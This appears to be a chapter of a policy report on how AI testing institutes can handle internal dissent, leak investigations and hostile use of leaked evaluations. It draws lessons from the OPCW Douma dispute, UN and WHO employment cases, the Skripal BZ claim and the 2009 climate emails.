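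American intelligence agencies already have a lawful way for employees to raise concerns outside the agency. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members may read classified information.

The procedure nearly failed in 2019. An intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it by the deadline. On 9 September, the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The government released the complaint 17 days later. Trump dismissed the inspector general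 the following April.

AI evaluation bodies can learn from this that officials find it much harder to sit on a secret objection once others know it exists, and that the people who receive objections need secure jobs.

The international network of testing institutes could set up one shared board, since few institutes will have enough cases to justify their own. The board might have nine members on single five-year terms, with no more than one from any country. They should include AI testers, specialists in biological and computer security, and at least two lawyers. No government should be able to remove its own national before the term ends. Three members would hear each case, none of them from the country of the institute or the developer, and none with recent income from the developer or its rivals.

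Security clearances are the hardest practical problem. A British clearance does not entitle a Kenyan expert to read American classified documents, and no international board can change that. But much of what evaluators hold is secret only by contract, so the developer can use the access agreement to let the board read it. For classified material, the institute would have to choose readers from the board members whose governments already have an agreement to share secrets. Members should read dangerous material on the institute's premises and take no copies away.

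A tester could go to the board once the internal review had rejected her objection or missed its deadline. If she had good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, she could go straight to the board. The board would confirm receipt within two working days and reply in writing within 20. If she reported an imminent danger, such as a flaw that attackers were about to exploit, the board would reply within three days.

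The board should decide whether the secret evidence supports her objection, whether the published wording misleads readers and whether anyone needs an urgent warning. It should not repeat the whole evaluation. It could tell the body to reopen the finding, correct a misleading sentence or publish a dissent that the body had wrongly refused. It could also warn a regulator or the maker of vulnerable software, but it should have no power to release dangerous detail. If the board missed its deadline, she could take the same material to a regulator or parliamentary committee that the body had named in advance and that could lawfully receive it.

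She should not need the board's permission to say that she disagrees. Once the body has published its finding and the internal review is over, she should be free to say something like this:

> I worked on the institute's test of model M. I disagree with its conclusion that M is below the threshold, and I think the risk is higher than the report suggests. I cannot discuss the evidence, but the review board has it.

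The confidentiality agreement should state this right explicitly. If she wants to say more, the board should check her text within ten working days and remove only what belongs in a protected tier, giving a reason for each cut. If the board does not answer in time, she could publish anything the body's paragraph markings show to be open.

Readers cannot check a statement of dissent that gives no reasons, and a tester with a weak objection could cause alarm while using secrecy as an excuse for not explaining herself. The body can respond by saying how many of her colleagues disagree with her and, once the board has finished, what it decided. This exchange is uncomfortable, but less harmful than forcing her to choose between silence and a leak.

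The statement would not work for a test the body has never announced, because it would reveal that the test took place. In that case, the board should decide after its review whether to disclose that there is a dispute. It should lean towards disclosure if the model is already on sale, since people are relying on a product whose safety the testers disagree about.

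## After a leak: investigation, discipline and appeal

A tester who can take her objection to a review board, and say in public that she disagrees, has less reason to leak. Someone will probably leak anyway. The body should write its procedure beforehand, because once a confidential document is in the newspapers, its managers will be angry and in a hurry. It should take these steps in order:

| Step | What the body should do | Time limit |
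|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Warn anyone the material could hurt and retire exposed test questions | Same day |
| Authenticate the document | Say whether it is genuine, complete and official | 2 working days |
| Separate the questions | Give the breach to investigators and the technical claim to an outside reviewer | 3 working days |
| Appoint investigators | Choose people who had no part in the disputed finding | 5 working days to appoint, 40 more to investigate |
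| Notify the accused | List each act, document, date and rule in writing | Before interviewing anyone as a suspect |
| Hear them | Show them the evidence and let them answer with an adviser present | 15 working days to reply |
| Decide | Have someone uninvolved rule on each charge and give reasons | 10 working days after the reply |
| Allow an appeal | Let a separate panel see the whole file | 30 working days to file, 60 to decide |

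The OPCW gathered evidence about the Douma leak thoroughly. But its Director-General confused the breach of confidentiality with the scientific dispute, and a tribunal later ruled that the OPCW had denied one of the accused inspectors due process.

### The first few days

The institute's response should depend on what was leaked. If a leaked transcript shows how to defeat a model's safeguards, the institute should call the developer within hours and ask whoever published it to remove the working steps. If the leak contains test questions, the institute should stop using them. If it contains only an argument about token budgets, nothing in it is dangerous, and trying to get copies removed will draw more attention to them.

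To authenticate a document, staff should compare it with the version in the body's records. They can then tell the public whether anyone has altered it, whether pages are missing and whether it was ever an official finding. Arias took 15 days to explain the status of Henderson's paper to member states. The group that published the paper claimed in a commentary that it was now "beyond reasonable doubt" that rebels had staged the attack, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*. Henderson had not gone that far. A prompt statement that the paper was a real analysis by an OPCW inspector, but not the mission's finding, would have been accurate and hard to exploit.

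The body should then open two inquiries. In one, investigators establish who disclosed what, to whom, and which rule that broke. In the other, an outside reviewer checks the technical claim, as in the ten-day review, without learning who the suspects are. The body should not delay either inquiry for the other, because it can find out whether a leaked document is right even if it never finds out who leaked it.

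The evaluation body may also need to cut off a suspect's access to sensitive files so that she cannot destroy evidence. It should do this quietly and keep paying her. Two days after Henderson's paper appeared, and before the inquiry had begun, the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted out of its headquarters. His contract was due to end shortly afterwards. The OPCW never established that he had sent the paper to the website.

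### What the OPCW's investigators found

Arias opened the formal investigation in July 2019 and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. In her *Opening remarks* to member states, Melono (2020) said that two outside investigators had helped her. They signed secrecy agreements, took security training and worked on encrypted laptops, while the OPCW kept all the evidence. These precautions are sensible because a leak inquiry collects in one place everything the body most wants to protect.

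The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current staff, former staff and outsiders. They recorded formal interviews if the witness agreed, and searched emails and other electronic records. They finished in February 2020, almost nine months after the leak.

The investigators' best evidence came from a USB drive that Henderson had given to the university professors who were helping him study the cylinders. Their forensic analysis found documents and images on it that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, the top of its three levels of confidentiality, although Henderson maintained that the drive held only public material. According to the OPCW, he had also sent drafts of his paper from a personal Gmail account and shown the paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. This evidence did not depend on anyone's memory or on whether the cylinders had fallen from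 the sky.

The case against Whelan was weaker. The OPCW found that after leaving he had kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The staff were bound by their own secrecy agreements, so the risk was smaller than from a USB drive in a university. Yet the OPCW assessed both men's breaches together, describing them as serious and as "deliberate and premeditated".

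The investigators could not establish who had sent the paper to the website, the question that had prompted the inquiry. They found an "insufficient evidential basis" for concluding that either man had done so. At least ten people had seen some version of the paper and could have passed it on: Henderson, two professors and the seven colleagues, whom he refused to name.

The OPCW offered to pay for each man to come to The Hague and comment on the draft report. Henderson did not respond, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered contrary to its procedures. Staff have a duty to cooperate with such inquiries, so the OPCW was entitled to record that neither man had done so. But it repeated the point immediately after admitting that it lacked evidence against each man, which encourages readers to treat non-cooperation as a sign of guilt. It also noted that it had rehired both men "at a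 lower level" some years earlier, which had no bearing on who had disclosed what.

The inquiry was also not fully independent. The outside investigators assisted Melono, who reported to Arias, and Arias decided the penalty. Arias had received Whelan's complaints about the Douma report, and his chief of staff had ordered the removal of Henderson's paper from the registry. When the head of a body is this involved in a dispute, somebody else should appoint the investigators, receive their report and decide how to respond. For AI institutes, the shared review board could do this, using members who have not already considered the technical objection.

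### What Arias said about the science

Arias presented the results to member states on 6 February 2020. According to Al-bab, he said the two inspectors "are not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support them. He also called their conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

The inquiry gave Arias no basis for that last remark. In April, the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW sent the organisation 11 questions with its *Note Verbal* (2020). In one, it asked why the OPCW had not dealt with the content of the leaked documents, given that a leak inquiry had confirmed they were real. The OPCW replied that the inquiry was meant to establish whether staff had broken their duty of confidentiality, and that its scope "was not to assess the content of the information". This was a proper limit for a leak inquiry, but Arias had already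 ignored it by using a disciplinary report to announce a scientific verdict.

The inquiry report had the same problem. To explain why the breaches were serious, the OPCW cited the "incomplete" information behind Henderson's paper and others' use of the paper to question the organisation's competence. But giving a professor a drive of protected files is the same breach whether or not Henderson was right about the hole in the roof.

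Mixing the questions made it easier for critics to dismiss the evidence about the drive. Five days after the briefing, Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) described the inquiry as an effort to "denigrate and discredit" the two men. The Nation complained that the leadership had attacked the inspectors without substantively explaining why it had left out their findings. The Courage Foundation, a campaign group that had hosted a presentation by Whelan, stressed that the inquiry had harshly criticized two scientists without finding the leaker. The critics had a fair point about the missing explanation, although none of them was neutral and they would probably have objected to any result.

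The remark also compromised the OPCW's later technical findings. When its identification team started work on Douma in January 2021, it had to test a theory that Arias, the head of the organisation, had already called wrong. The team's drop trials and simulations were good evidence, and Arias was probably right about the cylinders. But a sceptic could reasonably ask what would have happened to the team if it had disagreed with him.

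In Arias's defence, member states wanted to know whether they could still rely on the Douma report, and saying nothing might have looked like a retreat. He could have told them that the finding stood and that the three engineering experts would answer Henderson in writing by a set date. Outsiders were already discussing the substance of the dispute. Three weeks before the briefing, Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* (2020) had argued that Whelan overstated his chemistry and that the view he attributed to toxicologists did not fit the known effects of inhaling chlorine. Readers could check that argument in a way they could not check "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

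### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in late 2025, more than five years after the OPCW sanctioned him.

The published accounts of the ruling come from people with strong views about Douma. Al-bab is critical of Whelan, while the Syrian commentator Kevork Almassian and the journalist Aaron Maté, who has campaigned on the case for years, support him. They agree on the main points, that the tribunal found the OPCW had denied Whelan due process and ordered it to pay him 20,000 euros in damages. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal also set aside disciplinary decisions from 2020 and 2022, awarded another 2,000 euros for costs, and found that the OPCW had not properly told Whelan the charges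 before punishing him. Al-bab reports that he had originally sought 350,000 euros.

Al-bab and Almassian accept that the tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma, so supporters claim too much when they treat the judgment as proof that Whelan's science was right. The accounts differ over what the OPCW has to withdraw. Maté refers to the decision against Whelan, while al-bab thought the tribunal seemed to want the whole inquiry report withdrawn, and noted in spring 2026 that the report was still on the OPCW's website. The difference matters because most of the report's detailed findings concern Henderson, and a failure to notify Whelan does not change the facts about Henderson, such as what was on his USB drive.

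Whelan's own account suggests how the notice may have gone wrong. He says the OPCW told him in August 2019 that he was a suspect in the leak of Henderson's paper to the internet. The following February, it found too little evidence of that but held that he had discussed protected information with staff. If the August notice mentioned only the leak, the OPCW punished him for a different breach from the one it had notified him of. He also says it barred him for life from working there again, which is a harsh penalty for talking to people inside the organisation, even if he should not have done so.

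The case also made internal correspondence public. Whelan had written to Arias in March 2019 and received no reply. When he tried to arrange a meeting in April, the chief of staff replied that he could post another letter, after which a meeting might be possible. Arias finally replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement without addressing his concerns. In August, Whelan emailed two former colleagues who had been with him when the mission consulted toxicologists in Germany, to ask for help reaching Arias. They forwarded the email to the chief of staff, who told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

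Whelan learned of this instruction only because the OPCW gave the email to the tribunal as part of its defence. The instruction may have been justified, since staff should not talk informally with a suspect during an inquiry, but nobody told him where else to send his technical objection. The OPCW then cited his August email in the inquiry report as an attempt to recruit staff to a "campaign". An employee who reads that will hesitate to ask a colleague to pass a concern upwards.

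Maté (2026), in *Highly protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons*, adds that the OPCW also complained about the two letters to Arias, because they contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists. Sending secrets by post is risky, and a former employee arguably should not have been using them at all. But it is odd to accuse someone of a breach for telling the head of an organisation what its own investigators had learned. AI bodies can avoid this by giving former staff a secure way to submit objections for as long as they have the right to file them.

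Maté puts more weight on the OPCW's next statement, that the toxicologists' information had not appeared in the final report. He presents it as an admission that the OPCW concealed evidence ruling out chlorine. The filing confirms that the information was missing, which was one of Whelan's main complaints and should have had a public answer in 2019. It does not show why the OPCW left the information out, or that the toxicologists were right. They gave their opinion in June 2018, before the mission had finished its interviews and analysis.

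The OPCW and Whelan disagreed even about when he left the team. The OPCW told the tribunal that he completed his handover on 12 July 2018, then came to the mission's offices every day demanding to see questions from member states. Whelan says he asked once. He also quotes a letter in which Arias himself gave 3 August as the end of Whelan's time on the team. A dated team list would have settled when he left.

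In October 2019, however, while the inquiry was under way, Whelan presented emails, messages and draft reports to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. Al-bab calls this an apparently "flagrant breach" of the rules. The OPCW did not mention the meeting in its inquiry report. If the OPCW had put that charge to him in writing and heard his answer, the sanction might have been upheld.

### Ernest Hunt and the reporter

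The United Nations followed a much more careful procedure with Ernest Hunt, a pension fund official who secretly gave a reporter information about an investment. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's judgment in *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) describes the process. Investigators finished their report in July 2022. In September, the UN sent Hunt the report and a letter listing the allegations, and invited him to respond, which he did in December. In May 2023, the UN dismissed him with compensation and explained which allegations it considered proven and on what evidence. A first tribunal heard six witnesses, including Hunt, and upheld the decision. The Appeals Tribunal dismissed his appeal in June 2025, noting that he had not complained about due process during the investigation.

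Hunt's leak failed the UN's test for protection on several grounds. He and six colleagues had complained to the UN's internal investigators in July 2019, but he was in touch with the reporter by December, before the required six months had passed. The first tribunal also found that he had not shown that going to the press was necessary to avoid serious damage to the UN's operations, or that he had reason to fear retaliation from the officials who should have received his report.

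Hunt argued that the UN's Ethics Office had already recognised his July complaint as protected. The Secretary-General answered that a protected report does not excuse a later leak, even of the same information. AI bodies should adopt the same rule. A tester should not be punished for taking her evidence to the review board, but doing so should not give her permission to email it to a journalist the following month.

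The case is less useful for deciding the proper penalty for a leak. The UN also found that Hunt had harassed a junior colleague and helped to run a railway company without permission, and it punished everything together, so nobody can tell what penalty he would have received for the leak alone. A body should state a separate penalty for each breach, so that an appeal panel can remove one without guessing at the rest.

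The UN was at fault too. The first tribunal ordered the UN to hand over audit papers that Hunt had requested, but the internal investigators refused. The procedure was also slow. Hunt waited nearly three years after the leak for formal allegations, and nearly three more for the final judgment.

The two legal systems also require different amounts of proof. When dismissal is possible, the United Nations Appeals Tribunal requires "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that the facts are highly probable. The International Labour Organization's tribunal requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to Union Syndicale's *EPO*, a staff union's summary of the tribunal's 2018 rulings. The same evidence could therefore be enough to dismiss an official in New York but not one in The Hague. An evaluation body should tell staff which standard applies when they sign their secrecy agreements. "Clear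 and convincing" is a reasonable choice for dismissal, because leaks rarely leave perfect evidence and losing a career is too serious a penalty when the facts are merely probable.

### Francesco Zambon and the withdrawn report

Francesco Zambon's case began with a disputed report, not a leak. In 2020, he wrote a World Health Organization (WHO) report on Italy's early response to COVID-19, stating that Italy had not updated its pandemic plan since 2006. He alleged that a senior WHO official pressed him to write that Italy had updated it in 2016. He refused. The WHO put the report online and withdrew it less than 24 hours later. Zambon said that the WHO then demoted and isolated him.

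The fullest account of Zambon's appeal is the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, which comes from groups that supported him. The WHO's own appeal board recommended treating him as a whistleblower and paying him damages, but the WHO did not recognise him as one. In February 2025, the tribunal that would later rule for Whelan rejected Zambon's claim of retaliation. It held that he had a "personal interest" in the report and disregarded a threat of dismissal because it came before publication.

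On this account, the reasoning would exclude most evaluators who need protection. The evaluator who produced a test result is usually the person best able to notice that a manager has changed it, and she cares what happens to her work. A manager also gains most from threatening an evaluator before publication, while the evaluator can still change the text. An evaluation body should therefore state in its rules that working on a finding does not disqualify anyone from protection, and that protection begins when the evaluator raises the concern.

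Zambon did win 15,000 Swiss francs on a narrower point, his complaint that the official had publicly defamed him. The tribunal decided that the official had spoken in a personal capacity, but that the WHO should have distanced itself from the remarks. A rule of silence during a dispute should therefore cover every senior official, and the body should promptly disown any comment that breaks it.

This tribunal's judgments are almost always final. The Whistleblowing International Network cites a count in which only one of more than 160 requests to review a judgment had succeeded. The first decision and any internal appeal therefore have to be sound. The tribunal can order strong remedies when it finds a fault. In one case that Union Syndicale summarises, it ordered the European Patent Office to reinstate a dismissed employee and pay him 30,000 euros in damages. An AI body's appeal panel should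 also be able to reinstate dismissed staff.

### Penalties, public comment and a technical reply

The penalty should depend mainly on what someone disclosed and to whom:

| Breach | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| Telling the public that she disagrees, or disclosing open material | None |
| Discussing protected material with a colleague who has no need to know it | Written warning and training |
| Giving test questions or company secrets to an outsider | Loss of access for a fixed period, or dismissal if she meant to cause harm or caused a lot of it |
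| Publishing dangerous detail, or secretly passing secrets to a rival developer or a foreign intelligence agency | Dismissal and referral to the police |

The body should reduce a leaker's penalty if she tried the internal routes first and managers missed their deadlines, or if she removed the dangerous parts before sharing anything. It can increase the penalty if she lied to investigators. It can bar a leaker who has already left from returning for a few years, but should reserve lifetime bans for the most serious breaches.

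An evaluation body should not impose a harsher penalty because a leak embarrassed it. The UN treated the risk to its reputation as an aggravating factor in Hunt's case, and the OPCW did something similar with Henderson. This practice gives managers a reason to punish accurate criticism most severely, because accurate criticism usually embarrasses them most.

When a tester leaks information, the disciplinary panel should ask whether she had reasonable grounds for her concern and whether a lawful route was still open to her. It seems unfair to dismiss her if the leak revealed that a dangerous model was about to go on sale. But if the penalty depended on her being right, the panel would have to settle the science, and testers with reasonable but mistaken fears would lose their jobs while those who were right by luck kept theirs. If she reasonably feared imminent harm and nobody with the power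 to act would listen, the panel should not punish her for disclosing what was needed to prevent it.

While the inquiry is under way, the head of the body should not comment on anyone's guilt or on the science. A statement could be as short as this:

> The document published on Monday is a genuine draft by a member of our staff. It is not our finding. Independent investigators are examining how it became public. A separate reviewer is examining its technical claims and will publish an answer by 14 June.

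When the inquiry ends, the head can announce which rules someone broke but should leave the technical claims to the reviewer. The body should publish the technical reply within 20 working days of the leak, even if the investigators have not found the leaker. If the reviewer agrees with the leaked document, the body should still meet that deadline, correct its finding at once and let the disciplinary case continue separately.

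Embedded assessors need one more protection, because the company that suffers the leak also controls their access. The agreement should let the company suspend only the person under suspicion, so that the rest of the team can carry on. It should also require the company to give its reasons in writing, which Korbak says OpenAI did not do when it dismissed him. Otherwise, a company could end an awkward assessment by accusing one assessor of a leak.

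## How rival states and companies use leaks, and how to answer them

An inquiry into a leak can take months, and people who want to use the document will not wait for it. Usually, someone obtains a real document, picks out the most damaging passages and gets a third party to publish them. A government then raises them in an official forum, demands that the body reopen its finding, and tries to use the resulting doubt to win votes or budget cuts. That government may have had nothing to do with the leak.

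The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes how officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, allegedly stole records from anti-doping organisations after an investigator's report exposed state-run doping in Russian sport in July 2016. A supposed activist group, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, then published private information about some 250 athletes and contacted about 186 reporters. Many of the files were permissions to take medicines that are otherwise banned, so an innocent athlete's genuine record could look like proof of cheating. The group had also altered some of the files. These are accusations in an indictment, not court findings.

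### The BZ claim

In March 2018, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Four laboratories tested samples for the OPCW, which announced on 12 April that their results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

Two days later, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, had found a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. BZ incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. Lavrov said that NATO countries had stocked it and that Russia had never developed it. He said that Moscow had received the laboratory's findings confidentially, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

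The claim was partly true. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, explained that laboratories had reported an ingredient of BZ in a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared the sample as a quality check, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury. The result showed that the laboratories could detect the chemical the OPCW had put in the sample, but Lavrov presented it as evidence about the Skripals.

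It is not clear whether he knew what the result meant. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* corrects two other errors in his statement: BZ is not a nerve agent, and the Soviet Union had its own variant, Substance 78.

The OPCW's secrecy made the claim harder to answer. Spiez's spokesman said the laboratory's contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything, so only the OPCW could reply. Üzümcü opened the Council meeting on 18 April by saying his staff would not respond publicly to criticism from member states. He then gave the explanation in his closing remarks, which the OPCW published. This was a good reply because it was specific and came only four days after the claim. It gave the other governments on the Council an answer, though Russia still called the investigation "strange" the next day (The Moscow Times, *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe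 as 'Strange'*, 2018).

### The men in the car park

The day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians trying to hack the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes how they parked a hired Citroën beside the headquarters, with equipment for breaking into wifi networks in the boot and an antenna hidden under a jacket. One had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. They also had train tickets to Switzerland for the following Tuesday, and one had researched the Spiez laboratory online.

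This is strong evidence that the GRU tried to hack the OPCW, but it does not show how Lavrov learned about BZ. The Dutch say they stopped the men from getting into the OPCW's systems, and the men never travelled to Spiez. Dutch officials also said it was unclear whether the operation was connected to the Skripal case, according to the Oman Observer's *Dutch 'thwart' Russian cyber attack on OPCW*. Russia could have used an earlier hack or an informant. It may also have learned part of the story legitimately, since the OPCW had sent its classified report to every member state and Üzümcü said the laboratories' finding was in "the report".

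### Russia's letter of 26 April 2019

A year later, Russia sent the OPCW a critique of the Douma report. Henderson's paper was still unpublished, but al-bab found that parts of the critique closely resembled it. Henderson had written of a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", and Russia wrote of a "high probability that both cylinders were placed at Locations 2 and 4 manually".

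The resemblance suggests that Russia had seen the paper, but does not prove it. Al-bab compared Henderson's English with a translation from Russian, and engineers who reach the same conclusion may express it in similar terms. A later statement by Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, is better evidence. He said that shortly before the Executive Council met in March 2019, "it became known" that the mission's engineers disagreed with the report. By this account, Russia knew about the dispute two months before the public did. Arias also said he received the first sign of a leak in March. None of this shows who told Russia, or that Russia arranged for the paper to appear online.

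Russia used the dissent selectively. In its April letter, which the OPCW published with its replies, Russia mainly disputed how the cylinders had got to where they were found. It did not question the competence of the mission's experts or the possible presence of chlorine on the cylinders. After Whelan's doubts about chlorine became public that autumn, Russia used those too. By January 2020, Shulgin was accusing the mission of "pure falsifications".

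### Henderson and Bustani at the Security Council

On 20 January 2020, Russia invited members of the UN Security Council to an informal meeting about Douma. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, chaired the meeting. *Identical letters from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Nebenzia, 2020) includes a summary and the full statements of Shulgin and Henderson.

Henderson, an engineer, told the members that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard. He wanted the three official experts to defend their work alongside his. If they could not agree, he wanted impartial experts acceptable to both sides to decide. The request was reasonable, although he also called his own results "technically indisputable". His narrow request became part of the case that the attack was a hoax when the next speaker, the head of a Russian foundation, claimed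 to have "undisputable proof" that nobody had used chemical weapons in Douma.

Henderson says he asked for a technical discussion inside the OPCW in March 2019 and was told, among other things, that "this would play into the Russian narrative". If so, the refusal backfired, because he later repeated the request to Security Council members at a meeting run by Russia.

Shulgin also described asking the OPCW to publish the three experts' analyses. The OPCW refused, saying it had to protect the experts, and refused again when Russia asked for their reasoning without their names. Shulgin told the meeting that Russia now suspected the analyses did not exist. The suspicion was unfounded, but the OPCW's refusals had made it easy to voice. After the attempted hack, the OPCW reasonably feared for the experts and had grounds to withhold their names, but this did not justify withholding their calculations.

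While Russia held the presidency of the Security Council in October 2020, it proposed José Bustani as a speaker. Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, had left in 2002 and had never worked on Douma, but he had sat on the panel that heard Whelan in Brussels. Britain and five other Western members objected that he had nothing relevant to offer. He needed nine votes. According to the United Nations' *Despite COVID-19, Efforts to Verify Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons Stockpile Continue*, three members voted for him, six voted against and six abstained. Nebenzia then read out Bustani's statement.

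*Blocking and inviting civil society briefers to the UN Security Council* (Talmon, 2020) finds that the vote against hearing Bustani followed the rules but questions whether it was wise, since his statement entered the official record anyway. The Western members would have done better to let him speak and then ask what he knew about the cylinders. Instead they gave Russia a second complaint, that the West was silencing critics.

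Russia failed to turn the doubt into budget cuts. It had already opposed the OPCW's budget in November 2018, before the Douma leaks, because it objected to the organisation's new power to assign blame. A year later, Russia and its allies threatened to block the next budget if it funded the Investigation and Identification Team. Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters* (2019) says blocking the budget could have shut the organisation down. The leaks gave Russia new material for its existing campaign but apparently won it no new votes. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, compared with 99 to 27 the year before, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

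### The climate emails

In November 2009, someone hacked the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put more than 1,000 of its emails online less than three weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen.

Critics concentrated on a few phrases. In 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, had written that he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a decline in some tree-ring data, which follow temperatures well until about 1960 and then wrongly suggest cooling. He had replaced the later part of the line on a graph with thermometer readings. Thermometers showed no decline in global temperatures, and 1998 had been the hottest year on record, but Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, wrote in the *Washington Post* that scientists had tried to hide one.

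Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator told the BBC that the emails showed there was no connection between human activity and climate change. At the opening of the Copenhagen summit, the Saudi delegation said the affair had shaken trust in the science and called for an independent investigation.

Scientists explained the "trick" on a blog within a day or so, but the official inquiries took months. A parliamentary committee reported in March 2010 and a scientific panel in April. The fullest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, finished in July, almost eight months after the leak and long after the summit. It found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty and rigour. But it called Jones's graph misleading because he had not explained the switch to thermometer readings, and it criticised the unit for resisting requests for information. The leak had exposed real faults, but not the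 fraud that critics alleged. The university had commissioned both the April and July inquiries, so critics could question their independence.

The most persuasive part of Russell's inquiry was its re-test of the warming trend. His team downloaded public temperature records, wrote its own code and got a similar trend in less than two days, without the unit's help. The university could have asked outsiders to do this before Copenhagen.

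The IPCC also faced criticism that winter over a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In August 2010, the reviewers criticised the IPCC's slow response to errors. Over the next two years, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting mistakes, a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy. It also set up an executive committee that could act between meetings of governments.

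### What this could look like in AI

Governments already use AI test results to compete. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were less capable and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the result as proof of American dominance. That gave China a reason to call the tests political, even if the testers had done everything properly.

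In the first of three invented scenarios, a tester at an institute like CAISI writes a memo complaining that her team has spent less effort on getting safe answers from a foreign model than from domestic ones. The foreign government obtains the memo and passes it to a sympathetic website. The government then cites the website at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and demands that all the testers answer questions in public. Even without winning a vote, it can tell its companies to stop cooperating with the institute.

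The second scenario is an AI version of the BZ claim. An institute tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. To check its scoring, it also tests a copy with the safeguards removed, which fails 97 of 100 requests, as it should. A competitor gets hold of the score sheet, crops out the heading and shows customers the 97 real failures as if they came from the product. The institute could make this harder by writing "control: safeguards removed" in every row, so that a cropped image still shows it.

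In the third, a leaked 40-page report is genuine except for one page, where someone has changed a success rate from 34% to 54%, which puts the model above a 50% threshold. Journalists check a few of the other pages with staff, learn they are real, and assume the whole report is. If the institute calls the report a fake, someone can easily prove it wrong, but if it confirms the report is real, it endorses the false number.

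### How to answer

**The institute should register every draft before any leak.** Each evening, its software should run every page through a hash function, which turns text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives a completely different result. The software should first add a long random string to each page. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the wording of a short page could work out a score on it by trying every possible value until the fingerprint matched.

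fingerprint = SHA-256(random string + text of page)

The institute sends the fingerprints to a partner abroad, which records when they arrived but cannot use them to read the drafts. If someone forges page 7, the institute can release the real page 7 and its random string. Anyone can then check that the two produce the fingerprint the partner received months earlier. If the real page is too dangerous to publish, the review board can check it and announce the result.

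This method proves that a page existed by a certain date, but it doesn't rule out other versions. A page missing from the register could be a forgery or a draft that someone kept elsewhere. Henderson's paper was genuine even though Braha had ordered its removal from the OPCW's registry. The institute should search its staff's files before calling anything a forgery.

The register should also include notes of important meetings. One leaked OPCW document was an account of the June 2018 meeting at which toxicologists doubted that chlorine had caused the victims' symptoms. New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* reports that nobody had taken official minutes, and that Whelan wrote the account about two months later from his notes and memory. His account may be accurate, but notes that everyone present had checked in the week of the meeting would have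 been much harder to dispute.

**The institute should say what a leaked document is within two working days.** It should list which pages are genuine, which are altered and which it is still checking, then put the drafts in date order and mark the ones it adopted. Bellingcat ended up doing this for the OPCW, listing 13 documents, of which only two were official reports. Bellingcat considers it unfair to judge a body by its drafts. That is true of the body's conclusions, but a draft can still show that an important point was dropped, so the institute should explain any major change.

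The first public response to a leak must be accurate. The day after Henderson's paper appeared, the OPCW's press office said he had never been part of the mission, and people were soon arguing about his role in the mission as well as his engineering analysis.

**The outside reviewer should publish an answer to the most damaging technical claim within five working days.** This answer should be limited to facts already on record, such as "that row is a control". Harder questions can wait for the full technical reply, due within 20 working days of the leak. If a government responds with dozens more questions, the institute should answer each point once, in a public list. It should reopen the finding only for evidence that could change it.

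**The institute should release the data behind the disputed point.** If the dispute is about token budgets, it should publish the budget and outcome of every run, without the dangerous prompts. It can withhold the testers' names if they might face threats or hacking. Embedded assessors will need the company's permission to publish data, so their access agreement should list what they can release if someone challenges the finding.

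LMArena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed AI models, did something similar in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had come second in its rankings, but users noticed that Meta had entered an experimental version instead of the one it released. Within days, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers. It also tested the released version, which came 32nd. This case did not involve a leak, but LMArena settled the main question in about a week, and the re-test was more informative than a statement from either company would have been.

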